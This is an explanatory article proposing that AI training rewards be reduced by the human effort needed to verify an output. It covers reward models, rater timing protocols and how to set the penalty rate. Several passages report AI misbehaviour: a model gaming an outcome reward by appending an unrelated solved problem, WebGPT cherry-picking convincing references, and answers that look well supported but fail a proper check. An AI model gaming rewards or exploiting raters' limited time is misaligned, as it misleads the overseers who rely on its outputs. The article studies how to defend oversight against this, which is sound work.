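# Charging AI outputs for the human effort needed to verify them

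## Why the effort of checking belongs in the score

A checking charge is an amount that developers subtract from an AI output's training score for the human effort needed to verify it. It is a proposed remedy for a weakness in how companies train chatbots, research assistants and coding tools. Companies ask raters to judge outputs, then train the system to produce more of what the raters preferred. Most outputs offer some support for their claims, such as a quotation, a citation, a chain of reasoning or a passing test. This support can look convincing when raters don't have time to check it properly. If they approve it anyway, training makes that sort of support more common. With a charge, an answer that a person can verify in one minute scores higher than an equally good answer that takes twenty.

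### How ratings become a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, the output receives a numerical score called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward outputs more probable. In chess, the rules determine the reward, but no such rules exist for scoring written answers, and having a person score every trial answer would cost too much. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, developers therefore train a second language model, the reward model, to predict human preferences, and use its predictions as the reward.

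Raters usually do not hand out marks. They see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the standard way of turning such choices into a number, the Bradley-Terry model. Every answer has a score r, and the probability that a rater prefers answer i to answer j depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(i preferred to j) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

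Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead raises the chance to about 73%. Developers fit the reward model by adjusting it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. For each pair, they reduce the error −log σ(r of the chosen answer − r of the rejected answer), which is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 0.31 when the chosen answer leads by a point. The fitted reward model can then score new answers without a person, and reinforcement learning moves the answering model towards whatever scores well.

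*ScalePRM* (2025) describes a case from mathematics training in which the reward depended only on the outcome. The model failed a word problem about a woman's morning walk, then added an unrelated matrix multiplication, solved that correctly, and received the full reward of 1.0.

A Bradley-Terry reward model learns only from which answer in each pair won. The data don't record whether the rater spent twenty seconds or twenty minutes, or opened the cited page at all. Two answers that win equally often against the same rivals therefore get the same score, even if one takes ten times as long to verify. Effort may lower the score a little, since a tedious answer can annoy a rater and lose for that reason. But effort can also raise the score. If a rater gives up halfway and trusts the look of the citations, an answer can win because it was hard to check, and the reward then measures how well supported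 the answer appears to be.

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to search the web and collect passages as references, so that raters could judge an answer's accuracy without doing their own research. Comparing two answers still took about 10 minutes on average, or roughly 3,600 hours for some 21,500 comparisons. Raters could also grade the trustworthiness of sources and mark how well each claim was supported, but only their final verdict was used in training. Nakano and colleagues acknowledged that the procedure encouraged the model to cherry-pick references that raters would find convincing.

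Three months later, *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) described GopherCite, a DeepMind system that quoted its sources verbatim instead of linking to whole pages, partly to reduce raters' effort. Its reward model was trained on raters' preferences and on their yes-or-no judgements of whether an answer was both plausible and supported. Raters had to mark an answer as unsupported if they needed any further information to be convinced, which discouraged some answers that were laborious to check. But an answer that passed got the same "yes" whether its quotation took ten seconds or five minutes to check. Both teams tried to reduce the work of checking, but neither included it in the reward.

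### Human time as the limit on oversight

The essay *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that the more central case in supervising advanced AI is a system that takes too many actions for people to study each one fully, though they could understand any one of them given enough time. Discussions of oversight often focus instead on actions too subtle for any human to understand. When time is the constraint, the amount of human labour available per action determines the quality of oversight. A team with 1,000 hours to spend on 60,000 outputs has one minute for each, so it will usually miss a fault that takes six minutes to find, even though every member is capable of finding it.

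The essay concedes that its argument has a limit, because some actions could be so subtle that checking even one would take more effort than the whole project, making the check impossible in practice. It replies that much of the risk comes from early systems not far ahead of people, for which this extreme is implausible. That reply is a forecast, and it becomes weaker as models get further ahead of their checkers. The essay also suggests that if larger models learn more from each rating, developers may do best to collect far fewer ratings and make each one much more careful. This would allow more effort per check during training, but it would do little for the people who later have to decide whether to rely on the outputs.

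Software companies already face this problem, and it can be measured. To change a shared code base, a programmer submits a pull request, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one mid-sized firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with AI. Compared with early 2025, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load about doubled. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

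Human reviewers did not keep up. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got a written human comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. The median reviewer still commented on about three requests a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. Automated review filled much of the gap, rising from about 19% of requests to about 84%.

It is unclear whether more faulty code got through. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that reversals miss many defects and are a poor measure of how easy the code will be to maintain. The firm was also unusually favourable to AI, with no limits on tool spending. The evidence about human time is stronger, because the amount of careful reading stayed roughly the same while output tripled.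 The firm responded to this shortage of review time by moving review to machines. A checking charge would instead reduce the minutes of human review that each output needs.

*Ignore the Writing* (Kostakos, 2026) describes a similar problem in academic peer review, where one author can now generate more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a committee can read in a reviewing cycle. Reviewers used to treat length and polish as signs of work done, but authors can now use AI to produce both with almost no effort. This matters for raters too, although the article is a position paper and reports no measurements.

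### The formula and three answers

In its simplest form the remedy is one subtraction:

score = V − λC

V is the value of the output, meaning how accurate and useful a rater would find it in a well-founded verdict. C is the checking effort, meaning the time, expertise and steps a rater needs to reach such a verdict. λ (lambda) is the number of points deducted per unit of effort, and λC is the checking charge. When λ is zero, the formula reduces to ordinary training. Deductions are routine in this kind of training. For instance, Nakano and colleagues penalised their model for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

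For example, someone might ask whether a town's new bus lanes have shortened journeys, and the model could reply in three ways.

- Answer A quotes one sentence from the town's evaluation, with the page number, saying that buses on the main route now take four minutes less. A rater finds the sentence in half a minute. The answer is correct but narrow, and is worth 0.60.
- Answer B combines the evaluation, the operator's timetable records and a traffic count, and concludes that bus journeys became shorter and car journeys slightly longer. Checking the three sources and the step from them to the conclusion takes 2 minutes. The answer is worth 0.90.
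- Answer C is a fluent summary saying that everyone now travels faster, with a link to a long official report. It looks worth 0.85, and raters accept it after a quarter of a minute. A proper check takes 6 minutes and reveals that the report supports only a small part of the summary. The answer is worth 0.30.

C alone always means checking cost, and the third reply is always called "answer C". If we measure checking cost in minutes and deduct 0.1 points per minute, the scores are as follows.

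| | Looks worth | Is worth (V) | Minutes a rater spends | Minutes a sound check needs (C) | V − 0.1 × C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Answer B | 0.90 | 0.90 | 2 | 2 | 0.70 |
| Answer C | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 6 | −0.30 |

If raters go by appearances and there is no charge for checking, answer C scores 0.85, just behind B and far ahead of the honest quotation in A. The formula puts C last because of two separate effects. A sound check lowers its value from 0.85 to 0.30, and the charge then subtracts another 0.60. The rate charged per minute also determines how much usefulness to give up for easier checking. At 0.2 points per minute, A and B tie at 0.50, and at any higher rate the narrow quotation in A scores higher than B.

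Observed checking time, shown in the fourth column, is the time a rater actually spent. It is easy to record, so a developer might simply subtract it. Answer C would then score 0.85 − 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.825 and beat both other answers. But its quick approval is a false acceptance, meaning that the rater approved an output that is wrong or unsupported, and subtracting observed time would reward that mistake. The variable C therefore has to stand for the effort a sound check requires, which is much harder to measure than the time a rater spent.

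C should exclude both the computation used by automatic checks and the model's own thinking time. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) uses "verifier cost" to mean the price of having one AI model grade another's work, so a 99% saving means grading a hundred tasks for what one used to cost. C measures human effort instead. A program may run overnight to test a piece of code, but if a person can read and trust the result in ten seconds, C counts only those ten seconds. Likewise, a model might work for an hour to find the single passage that settles a question, and the resulting answer may take a person very little effort to check. A penalty on long thinking would discourage that search.

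### How far practice has got

Searches of preprints and the web up to early December 2026 found no published training run that subtracts measured human checking time from a language model's reward. They did not cover news or system cards, the documents that laboratories release with new models, so a company may have tried this without reporting it in a research paper.

The closest published experiment is in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (Pang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which trained models to answer questions about images. Before training, 65 volunteers judged whether statements matched pictures, with five people per item and a 20-second limit. Every correct answer from a model earned the same reward, but the penalty for a wrong answer was proportional to 1 − a, where a is the share of volunteers who judged the item correctly. An error on an item that one volunteer in five got right therefore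 drew four times the penalty of an error on an item that four in five got right. Across three models, accuracy on the hard-to-check items was 5.78 to 9.72 percentage points higher than with training on correctness alone.

In a follow-up test, ten people looked at 100 faulty image descriptions from each version of one model, without knowing which version had written which. They caught 70% of the original model's errors but only 60% after it was trained on correctness alone, and they took longer, 13.15 seconds against 12.39. After training with the weighted penalty, they caught 77.2% in 11.84 seconds. The exact figures deserve little weight because the test used only ten people and one model. But the drop from 70% to 60% is what one would expect if training for correctness removes the easy errors first and leaves the ones that people miss.

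This penalty differs from a checking charge in two respects. First, Pang and colleagues recorded response times and used them to help sort items into easy and hard, but based the reward only on the volunteers' accuracy. Second, each question had a fixed penalty for wrong answers, so a correct answer incurred no penalty however laborious it was to verify, and a model could not reduce the penalty for a wrong one by offering clearer support.

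*Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents that interrupt users with questions, uses almost the same formula. It defines the utility of a session as the task reward minus λ times a "user-attention cost", where λ is the reward a user would give up to avoid one unit of that cost. Each question adds one unit, plus up to one more for being hard to read and up to one more for being avoidable, as judged by another AI model. When two conversations contained the same number of questions, human annotators agreed with the measure 75% of the time about which had demanded more effort. Zhang and colleagues used the formula to compare finished agents and did not train on it, and the effort they measured was that of answering questions rather than verifying claims.

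Other researchers predict checking effort to sort outputs. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) analyses 33,707 pull requests written by AI agents and estimates which ones will need the most human work, using features such as file type and size of change. Maintainers can then reject those early, but the estimate is not used to train the agents that wrote them. Training can also make outputs easier to check without penalizing them for the human time they take. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, obtained smaller bug fixes that worked equally well, and Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-verifier games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a large model to write solutions that a smaller model could check.

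## Measuring checking cost with human raters

Developers can estimate C more closely than timing alone allows if they decide in advance what raters will judge, when the timing starts and stops, and how to tell afterwards whether a verdict was right.

### The timing protocol

Developers begin by choosing the unit that raters judge, which can be a single claim, a sentence or a whole answer. *Attributable by Construction* (Guan, 2026) measured how long three raters took to judge single claims from news summaries written by three AI systems, with 255 claims from each system. They took 31 seconds per claim on average when the system cited a whole passage, 14 seconds when it cited exact stretches of text, and 9 seconds with Guan's own system, which cited even shorter stretches.

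Times for small units are easy to compare, but their sum can understate the time needed to check a whole answer. An answer with ten claims at 9 seconds each takes longer than 90 seconds to check if its conclusion depends on combining them, because the rater has to check that step too. Timing the whole answer captures this extra work, but Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) point out in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* that a badly cited answer can then look quick to verify, because a sentence with no citation adds no checking time. When they timed whole answers, they used only those with a citation in every sentence.

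Raters also need an exact question. Guan asked whether the displayed material established the claim by itself, and told raters to disregard anything else they knew. The interface showed only the cited text, so they could not look elsewhere. A claim copied faithfully from a mistaken source will pass, because raters are judging support rather than truth. The design also leaves out the time a reader would spend finding the passage in its source. For an answer that links to a long report, as answer C did, this search may take most of the checking time, so raters should be timed doing it.

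Timing normally runs from when the output appears until the rater submits a verdict. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026), people solving search and coding problems started a stopwatch only after reading the task once in full, and different people's times agreed closely. Raters who check answers instead of solving problems could likewise read the question before the clock starts, but reading the output is part of the checking effort and should count.

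The rater's steps are also worth logging. *TQTS-Bench* (2026), a set of test questions about databases, came with a review tool that records active review time and every query run, annotation, decision and arbitration. For cited answers, a similar log would list the sources opened, the searches made and the tests run. If a rater approves answer C in fifteen seconds and the log shows that they never opened the report, the developer knows not to treat fifteen seconds as the time needed for a sound check.

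The last item to record is whether the rater's verdict was right, which requires outputs whose faults the researchers already know. For *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*, Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023) checked AI-written summaries of basketball games by hand against the match statistics, then made copies in which they changed one number by at most two. Without known faults, researchers can measure only whether raters agree, and raters can agree on a mistake. Guan's raters scored 0.68 for agreement, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

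The time raters spend checking gives little indication of their accuracy. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people reviewing AI-suggested annotations spent an average of 55 seconds both when their own answers were right and when they were wrong.

A rater who guesses on a yes-or-no question is right about half the time, so a correct verdict may be luck. If raters are right in 75% of cases and every unfounded verdict is a coin toss, then half of the verdicts are well founded and half are guesses, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Discarding the times for wrong verdicts removes only half of the guesses, and the rest still lower the average checking time if guessing is quick.

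### Time to verify and the rater's own baseline

In a Stanford study of cited answers, Worledge and colleagues measured "time to verify", the clock time a person takes to decide whether the sources cited for a sentence support everything the sentence claims.

Raw times depend heavily on who does the checking. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people compared the same 60 pairs of stories, and their median times per pair ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. The researchers considered whether the fastest rater had been careless but kept the data, because the rater was a professional reader who worked at a steady pace and leaving the ratings out did not distort the overall result. This fourfold spread between competent raters is larger than many differences between outputs that a developer would want to detect.

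To correct for this, Worledge and colleagues divided each time by the same rater's average time on a common kind of item, sentences built from direct quotations:

relative time = t / b

Here t is the rater's time on the sentence and b is that rater's average time on the quoted sentences. A result of 2 means the sentence took the rater twice as long as a quoted sentence does on average. Raters judged the quoted sentences alongside the other kinds throughout the study, so the correction also allows for raters getting faster with practice.

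For example, suppose a fast reader checks output X and a slow reader checks output Y.

| | Baseline (b) | Output checked | Time taken (t) | Relative time (t / b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast reader | 10 seconds | X | 20 seconds | 2.0 |
| Slow reader | 30 seconds | Y | 45 seconds | 1.5 |

Y took more than twice as long to check as X in raw time, but X took longer relative to the reader's usual speed. The fast reader needed twice as long as usual for X, while the slow reader needed 1.5 times as long as usual for Y. To express C as a time, a developer can multiply the relative times by the average baseline of all raters. If that average is 20 seconds, C is 40 seconds for X and 30 seconds for Y.

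Dividing a rater's checking time by their baseline time assumes that a slow reader is slower by the same factor on everything, which is only roughly true. A transport planner may check the bus-lane answers quickly but be no faster than anyone else on the baseline sentences, so relative times still reflect familiarity with a topic. If a rater skims the baseline items, their relative times for all other outputs will also be too high. Developers can reduce both problems by choosing baseline items on the same subject as the outputs and planting errors in them.

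Statistical models offer an alternative to a fixed baseline. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) reports 180 sessions in which people labelled videos with or without suggestions from an AI. The researchers fitted a model of this form:

log t = average + rater + video + condition + noise

On a logarithmic scale, taking three times as long always adds the same amount, so the rater term has the same effect as the division. The video term separately accounts for each video's difficulty. The estimate for working with suggestions was −0.263, and since e^(−0.263) is about 0.77, suggestions cut the time by about 23%. The raw averages fell by the same proportion, from 190 seconds to 146.

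Raters differ under either method. In *VERA* (2026), ten people answered questions about AI systems using raw files and a dashboard. Their median time per question was 56 seconds with the files and 30 with the dashboard, but the difference was not statistically significant. People who already read the files accurately mostly became faster, while those who had got every answer wrong gained correct answers instead. One of them went from no correct answers to two but took twenty seconds longer. Another participant's times reflected how long they took to give up, not how long they took to read. The pattern is tentative with only ten people, but it shows how an average time can miss an improvement in checking.

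### Practice, order and interruptions

People speed up as they learn a task. In *Bias in the Loop*, participants spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three items and 48 seconds on each later one. If every rater saw one system's outputs first, those outputs would look harder to check than they are. Practice items reduce this effect. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues gave three practice rounds, and Guan gave twenty practice items with feedback.

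Rotating the order in which raters see the systems balances out any remaining order effects. With systems 1, 2 and 3, one rater sees them in the order 1-2-3, another in the order 2-3-1 and a third in the order 3-1-2, so each system comes first, second and third equally often. Guan used this arrangement, which is called a Latin square. *AnnoABSA* (2026) describes a similar rotation for eight people who labelled opinions in text with and without AI suggestions. The two sessions were on separate days so that fatigue from one would not affect the other.

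A rater who has just checked one answer to a question will check another answer to it faster, because they have already read some of the sources. Worledge and colleagues prevented this by never showing a rater two versions of an answer to the same question. Guan let raters see related items from all three systems, but kept them at least twenty items apart.

Interruptions can also inflate checking times. Guan treated any time over 120 seconds as an interruption and dropped it from the timing figures, but kept the verdict. This removed 14 of 765 items. Guan also reported medians, which a few long pauses barely affect. These were 27, 13 and 8 seconds and showed nearly the same pattern. The cutoff suits claims that take half a minute at most to check. Answer C needs six minutes, so the cutoff would drop the time for every sound check and keep the times for hasty approvals. A better rule for long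 tasks is to pause the clock when the rater stops scrolling, typing or opening sources, although the rater may still be thinking.

Time limits, such as the one Pang and colleagues set, also cut off long checks. Kirchner and colleagues allowed 45 seconds per solution in their prover-verifier experiments. With a limit, researchers can compare how often people are right within the time allowed, but they can't measure how long a reliable check takes.

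How raters are paid can also distort their checking times. Guan paid raters by the hour because a fee per item would have rewarded speed, which the study was measuring. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues instead paid a bonus for each correct verdict.

### Time, accuracy and felt effort

The basketball study tested SymGen, a method that links numbers in an AI-written text to the table cells they came from, so that a reader can point at a number to see its source. Sixty people each judged four summaries, two with links and two without. The timer started when the page loaded and stopped when they said whether the summary matched the statistics. They rated their confidence and how easy the decision had been afterward, so those questions did not add to the measured time.

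With links, people took 1.98 minutes on average instead of 2.50, about a fifth less time, and were equally likely to spot errors. Their impressions improved as well, with ratings of ease rising from 3.63 to 4.14 out of 5 and confidence from 4.44 to 4.63. The texts came from GPT-4 and the task was looking up numbers in a table, so the size of the saving is weak evidence about current models or harder material.

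Checking the work of an AI agent is harder, because the agent may have visited a dozen web pages before giving its answer. Systems usually show a trace, which is a record of the agent's plan and actions, with screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people use such traces, each with twelve employees of a large technology firm. The agent was Magentic-UI, which browses the web and runs code.

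The researchers first watched people use the existing trace while several tasks ran at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price that it could not find. Half of the affected participants noticed, and none of them reached the correct answer. Participants also found the traces long and repetitive.

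The researchers then tried three shorter formats: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with clickable evidence, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People judged finished answers, some of which were wrong.

| | Correct verdicts | Wrong answers caught | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 57% | 39% | 391 seconds |
| Text with evidence | 63% | 52% | 390 seconds |
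| Checklist | 77% | 65% | 525 seconds |

Participants preferred the checklist on average even though it took the longest, so preference is a poor measure of how long checking takes. In the logged steps, they returned to the full trace eight times with the checklist, four with the flowchart and two with the text, which suggests that some of the extra time went into looking at more evidence.

However, the times are rough because they include thinking aloud and typing explanations. Each format also came with different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. Participants could also answer that they had insufficient information. The researchers realised during the study that this was a reasonable answer for several tasks, and they had to decide which ones before analysing the results. That decision should be made at the start of the protocol.

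In the last study, the researchers compared the full trace plus the checklist with the trace alone. Each participant used both interfaces, with the order and tasks balanced, and timing ended when they submitted a yes-or-no verdict. The average time fell slightly, from 233 seconds with the trace alone to 221 with both, and correct verdicts rose from 73% to 77%, a difference of two verdicts out of 48. The study was too small to establish either change. Correctly identifying a wrong answer took 230 seconds instead of 271, but that estimate is also uncertain. A reminder at five minutes probably shortened some of the longest checks.

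Confidence changed more than the verdicts did. Among people who accepted a wrong answer, average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface. A developer who asked raters how easy or certain a check felt, instead of timing them and counting the planted errors they caught, would have recorded an improvement here, though the verdicts give little evidence of one. Felt effort is still worth recording in its own column, since tiring checks may lead people to stop checking.

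### Checking time at work

*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani et al., 2025) measured checking during ordinary work at Meta, whereas laboratory raters know they are being timed and have nothing else to do. When a reviewer asks for a change in a colleague's code, Meta's tool generates a patch to make it. The company ran a randomised trial from 17 October to 21 November 2024 to find out whether these patches slowed down reviews. One group worked without them and the other saw patches written by GPT-4o.

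Showing the patches to reviewers lengthened the time code spent in review by 5.5%, including the wait for a reviewer to start. The time reviewers spent actively looking at the code rose by 6.7% according to the results table, although the text gives 5.5% for this too. The full time from submitting the code to closing the review, which also includes the author's corrections, rose by 3.0%, but this could have been chance. Reviewers said they felt obliged to read and vet each patch before approving the code. Reviews took longer even when people looked at a patch and neither accepted nor rejected it.

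Meta then collapsed the patches for reviewers, who could still open them, but kept showing them to authors. In a second trial, from late November to December, time in review was 0.42% longer and active viewing time 1.24% longer than without patches, but neither difference was statistically significant. Authors used the patches at almost the same rate as before.

The trials show that even optional AI output can give people checking work they didn't ask for. The redesign spared reviewers that work by leaving the patches to the authors, but it didn't make any patch easier to check. Developers who measure checking effort in a workplace therefore need to include everyone who checks the output. The trials didn't need individual baselines, because random assignment puts similar proportions of fast and slow reviewers in both groups. But they didn't measure whether reviewers' verdicts were right,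 so they can't show how much of the extra time was needed for a sound check.

Checking an output takes much more effort in demanding fields. For *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had four undergraduates judge 864 proofs written for 18 competition problems in mathematics. Two of them judged each proof, and a third settled any disagreement. The work took about 90 hours, or a little over six minutes of labour per proof. Since every proof had at least two readers, a reading averaged about three minutes at most.

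That is probably less time than an isolated check would take. Each problem had 48 proofs, so the annotators could reuse their understanding of the problem, while someone who receives a single proof has to understand the problem from scratch. Yang and colleagues also reported only total hours, which is enough for a budget but not for identifying which proofs took long to check.

### What a long check means

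Checking an answer can take a long time for at least three reasons: the answer is poorly supported, the question is hard, or the rater is careful. Only the first is a reason to prefer a different answer to the same question. A charge based on raw checking times would also penalise answers because the question was hard or the rater was careful.

Several people should check the same output, and the study should compare each person's time with their own baseline, so that differences between raters aren't mistaken for differences between outputs. Planted errors help distinguish careful raters from merely slow ones, because careful raters catch more of them. If the slowest rater also catches the most errors, that person's times may be the best available estimate of C, and the faster times may be too low.

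To separate the question's effect on checking time from the output's, raters should check several outputs for each question. Suppose two answers about the date of a treaty have relative times of 2 and 4, and two answers about the side effects of a drug have relative times of 6 and 12. Ranking all four by time would put the treaty answer at 4 ahead of the drug answer at 6, even though the treaty answer took twice as long to check as the other treaty answer, and the drug answer took half as long as the other drug answer. Times should therefore be compared only within each question. Different raters should check the answers to a question, or the same raters should check them with a long gap in between, so that what they learn from one answer does not speed up checking the other.

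The second agent study lacks such a comparison. With the text format, people spent an average of 294 seconds on wrong answers and 574 on right ones, while with the flowchart they spent longer on wrong answers. Each format had only one task with a right answer, so the differences in time could have come from the format, the task or the correctness of the answer.

Even among answers to the same question, a longer check does not always mean worse support. Answer B about the bus lanes took four times as long to check as answer A because it established more. The cleanest comparison keeps the text fixed and changes only the support. In the SymGen study, some people saw summaries with links and others saw the same summaries without them. The wording and statistics were identical, so the saving of about half a minute can be attributed to the links.

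A wrong output does not always take longer to check. Worledge and colleagues found that people spent more time on sentences that the citations did not support, so the researchers repeated their comparison using only supported sentences. In *Bias in the Loop*, however, people spent about the same time on incorrect suggestions (54 seconds) as on correct ones (55 seconds). Developers therefore cannot treat checking time as a sign of whether an output is correct.

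With three answers per question and three raters per answer, these comparisons require nine timed checks per question. At three minutes per check, roughly the pace of the ProofVerifier annotators, a thousand questions would take raters 450 hours in total.

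## Combining time, expertise and steps into one price

A timed check gives a developer a number of minutes, a record of who spent them and a list of steps. To charge for the check, the developer has to combine these into one number. A simple way is to convert everything into minutes of a generalist's time:

C = g + w × e + u × n

Here g and e are the minutes that generalists and specialists need, one specialist minute counts as w generalist minutes, n is the number of separate steps, and u is an extra charge per step. Suppose an answer recommends a drug dose. A generalist needs two minutes to find the cited trial and confirm the quotation, and a pharmacologist needs one minute to judge whether the trial applies to this patient. With w = 5 and no charge for steps, C = 2 + 5 × 1 = 7 units, compared with 3 if all minutes counted equally.

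### Weights from wages and from scarcity

Wages are the easiest source of weights. Mercor, which hires experts to help train AI, has listed jobs paying from $10 an hour for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts (Fortune, 2026). If a developer pays generalists $30 an hour and finance specialists $150, the specialists' time gets a weight of 5 relative to the generalists'.

The result depends on whose wage figures the developer uses. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared AI models with professionals on tasks from 44 occupations. Experts took an average of 109 minutes to review a piece of work, and the researchers used median wages to price each review at $86. That is about $47 an hour, while Mercor claims an average rate of $86 an hour. The comparison is rough because the two averages cover different occupations. But Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that median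 wages probably understate the market cost of their experts, who had an average of 14 years of experience.

Experts may also need less time, which offsets some of their higher pay. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a theoretical paper, define the cost of verifying a task as:

cost = wage × feedback time / experience

Feedback time is how long it takes to find out whether an output is right, from milliseconds for a compiler error to years for an investment. Experience shortens the wait because an expert can anticipate the outcome. If a checker with twice the experience takes half as long but earns three times as much, the check costs 1.5 times as much. Catalini and colleagues call this "verification cost disease". The minutes and the weight in a checking charge must therefore come from the same kind of rater. A developer who combines a specialist's short time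 with a generalist's weight will set C too low.

Wages don't show whether a specialist has any time free. A weight based on scarcity is the developer's gain from one more specialist minute divided by the gain from one more generalist minute. If the first would add 0.50 points of value and the second 0.10, the weight is 5. If the only two pharmacologists have a full queue this week, the weight could be 20 at the same pay. If they are idle, it falls to 1, because they can do generalist checks too. *CLAUSE* (2025), which describes a system that answers questions from a network of linked facts, applies the same idea to computing resources. It sets separate prices for the size of the network searched, the number of steps and the amount of text, each equal to the accuracy gained from one more unit.

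Wage weights suit a developer who can hire more specialists at the going rate; otherwise, scarcity weights are more suitable. Automated judges could relieve a shortage of specialists, but developers need human labels to measure the judges' errors. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tested 56 pairings in which one model judged another's answers to a set of exam questions. In only 6 pairings did using the judge take fewer human labels than direct human checking to estimate accuracy with the same precision. Using one judge that was right 84% of the time took about four times as many human labels as direct checking.

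### What a step adds to the minutes

Every check a person makes is another chance for a mistake. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) models a person who questions an AI system about a claim and rejects it as soon as one check fails. More checks make it harder for a false claim to get through, but a mistake on any one of them can lead the person to reject a true claim.

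In one of their examples, a check misses a false claim up to 20% of the time even when the person does it correctly. The person does the first check correctly 98.5% of the time, and this rate drops by 0.1 percentage points with each further check. One check may let through 21% of false claims, while two let through less than 5%. A true claim has at least an 80% chance of surviving 11 checks, but with 12 checks that minimum falls to 78%.

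A developer can convert this risk into units of C. If each step carries a 2% chance that the rater wrongly rejects a good answer worth 0.50 points, the expected loss is 0.01 points per step. At a price of 0.1 points per unit, that equals 0.1 units, so four steps would raise C for the drug answer from 7 to 7.4. The measured time already includes the minutes each step takes, so u should cover only the risk of error.

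A flat charge per step can penalise an answer for being divided into steps that make it easier to check. In the same model, people become less reliable the more they have to keep in mind, so several small checks can be more reliable than one large check that takes the same total effort. A proof laid out in ten short steps may be easier to verify than the same proof in one block, yet it would incur ten times the step charge. The model's formula for reliability is an illustration and isn't based on human data. Developers should therefore measure how often their own raters make mistakes, and set u to zero where extra steps don't cause more of them.

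### Deriving λ from a time budget

The price of checking, λ, can come from the limit on raters' time. Suppose the developer wants the highest average value while keeping the average checking cost within a budget b. The standard method, the Lagrange multiplier, replaces the limit with a price and maximises:

average V − λ × (average C − b)

The term λb is the same whatever the model answers, so this amounts to giving each answer the score V − λC.

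In the bus-lane example, answer A is worth 0.60 and takes 0.5 minutes to check, while answer B is worth 0.90 and takes 2 minutes. Suppose raters have an average of 1.5 minutes per answer. If a share x of the answers are like B and the rest are like A, checking uses all the available time when 0.5 × (1 − x) + 2x = 1.5, which gives x = 2/3 and an average value of 0.80.

With another 0.1 minutes per answer, the share of B could rise by 0.1 / 1.5, or about 6.7 percentage points. Each switch from A to B adds 0.30, so the average value would rise by 0.02. One more minute is therefore worth ten times as much:

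λ = (0.90 − 0.60) / (2 − 0.5) = 0.20

A and B tie at this price, so a mixture of the two can be optimal. The price changes with the budget. The table assumes that an unanswered question is worth nothing and needs no checking.

| Budget per answer | Best use of it | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.5 minutes | Some answers like A, some questions unanswered | 1.20 |
| Between 0.5 and 2 minutes | A mixture of A and B | 0.20 |
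| More than 2 minutes | Only answers like B | 0 |

The right price also changes as the model learns. If it found a way to present B so that raters could check it in one minute, every answer could be B within the 1.5-minute budget, and λ would fall to zero. Developers can adjust the price during training with a simple rule:

new λ = λ + η × (average C / b − 1), but never below zero

The step size η sets how fast the price λ changes. λ rises when the average check takes longer than the budget and falls when it takes less. *LACONIC* (2026) uses this rule, with an upper limit on λ, to control the length of a language model's answers.

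With η = 0.05 and a budget of 1.5 minutes, a model that always picks the higher-scoring answer gives B while λ is below 0.20. Checks then average 2 minutes, and each update raises λ by about 0.017. Above 0.20, the model switches to A, checks average 0.5 minutes, and each update lowers λ by about 0.033. λ therefore rises twice for every time it falls, so the model gives B two thirds of the time and the average check takes the budgeted 1.5 minutes.

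Such swings can disrupt training. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), which trains customer-service agents to keep costs such as compensation within a budget, warns that simple updates often oscillate and overshoot. Its rule responds to both the current gap between costs and budget and the gap accumulated over earlier updates.

If a developer enters observed checking time into either rule, time will seem to be left over when raters hurry, and λ will fall even though the answers are no easier to verify.

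### Raters choose how much to check

Raters choose how closely to check an output based on what they expect to gain. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task alone or hand it to an AI system. A worker who hands it over also chooses a depth of checking, s, from 0 to 1. Deeper checks catch more errors, but each extra bit of depth catches fewer than the last and takes at least as much effort. A worker who finds an error redoes the task.

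In their main example, the worker gains 8 from a correct result and loses 6 from a wrong one. The AI is right 65% of the time and the worker 75%. A check of depth s costs s and catches this share of the AI's errors:

share caught = 1 − 1 / (1 + 2αs)

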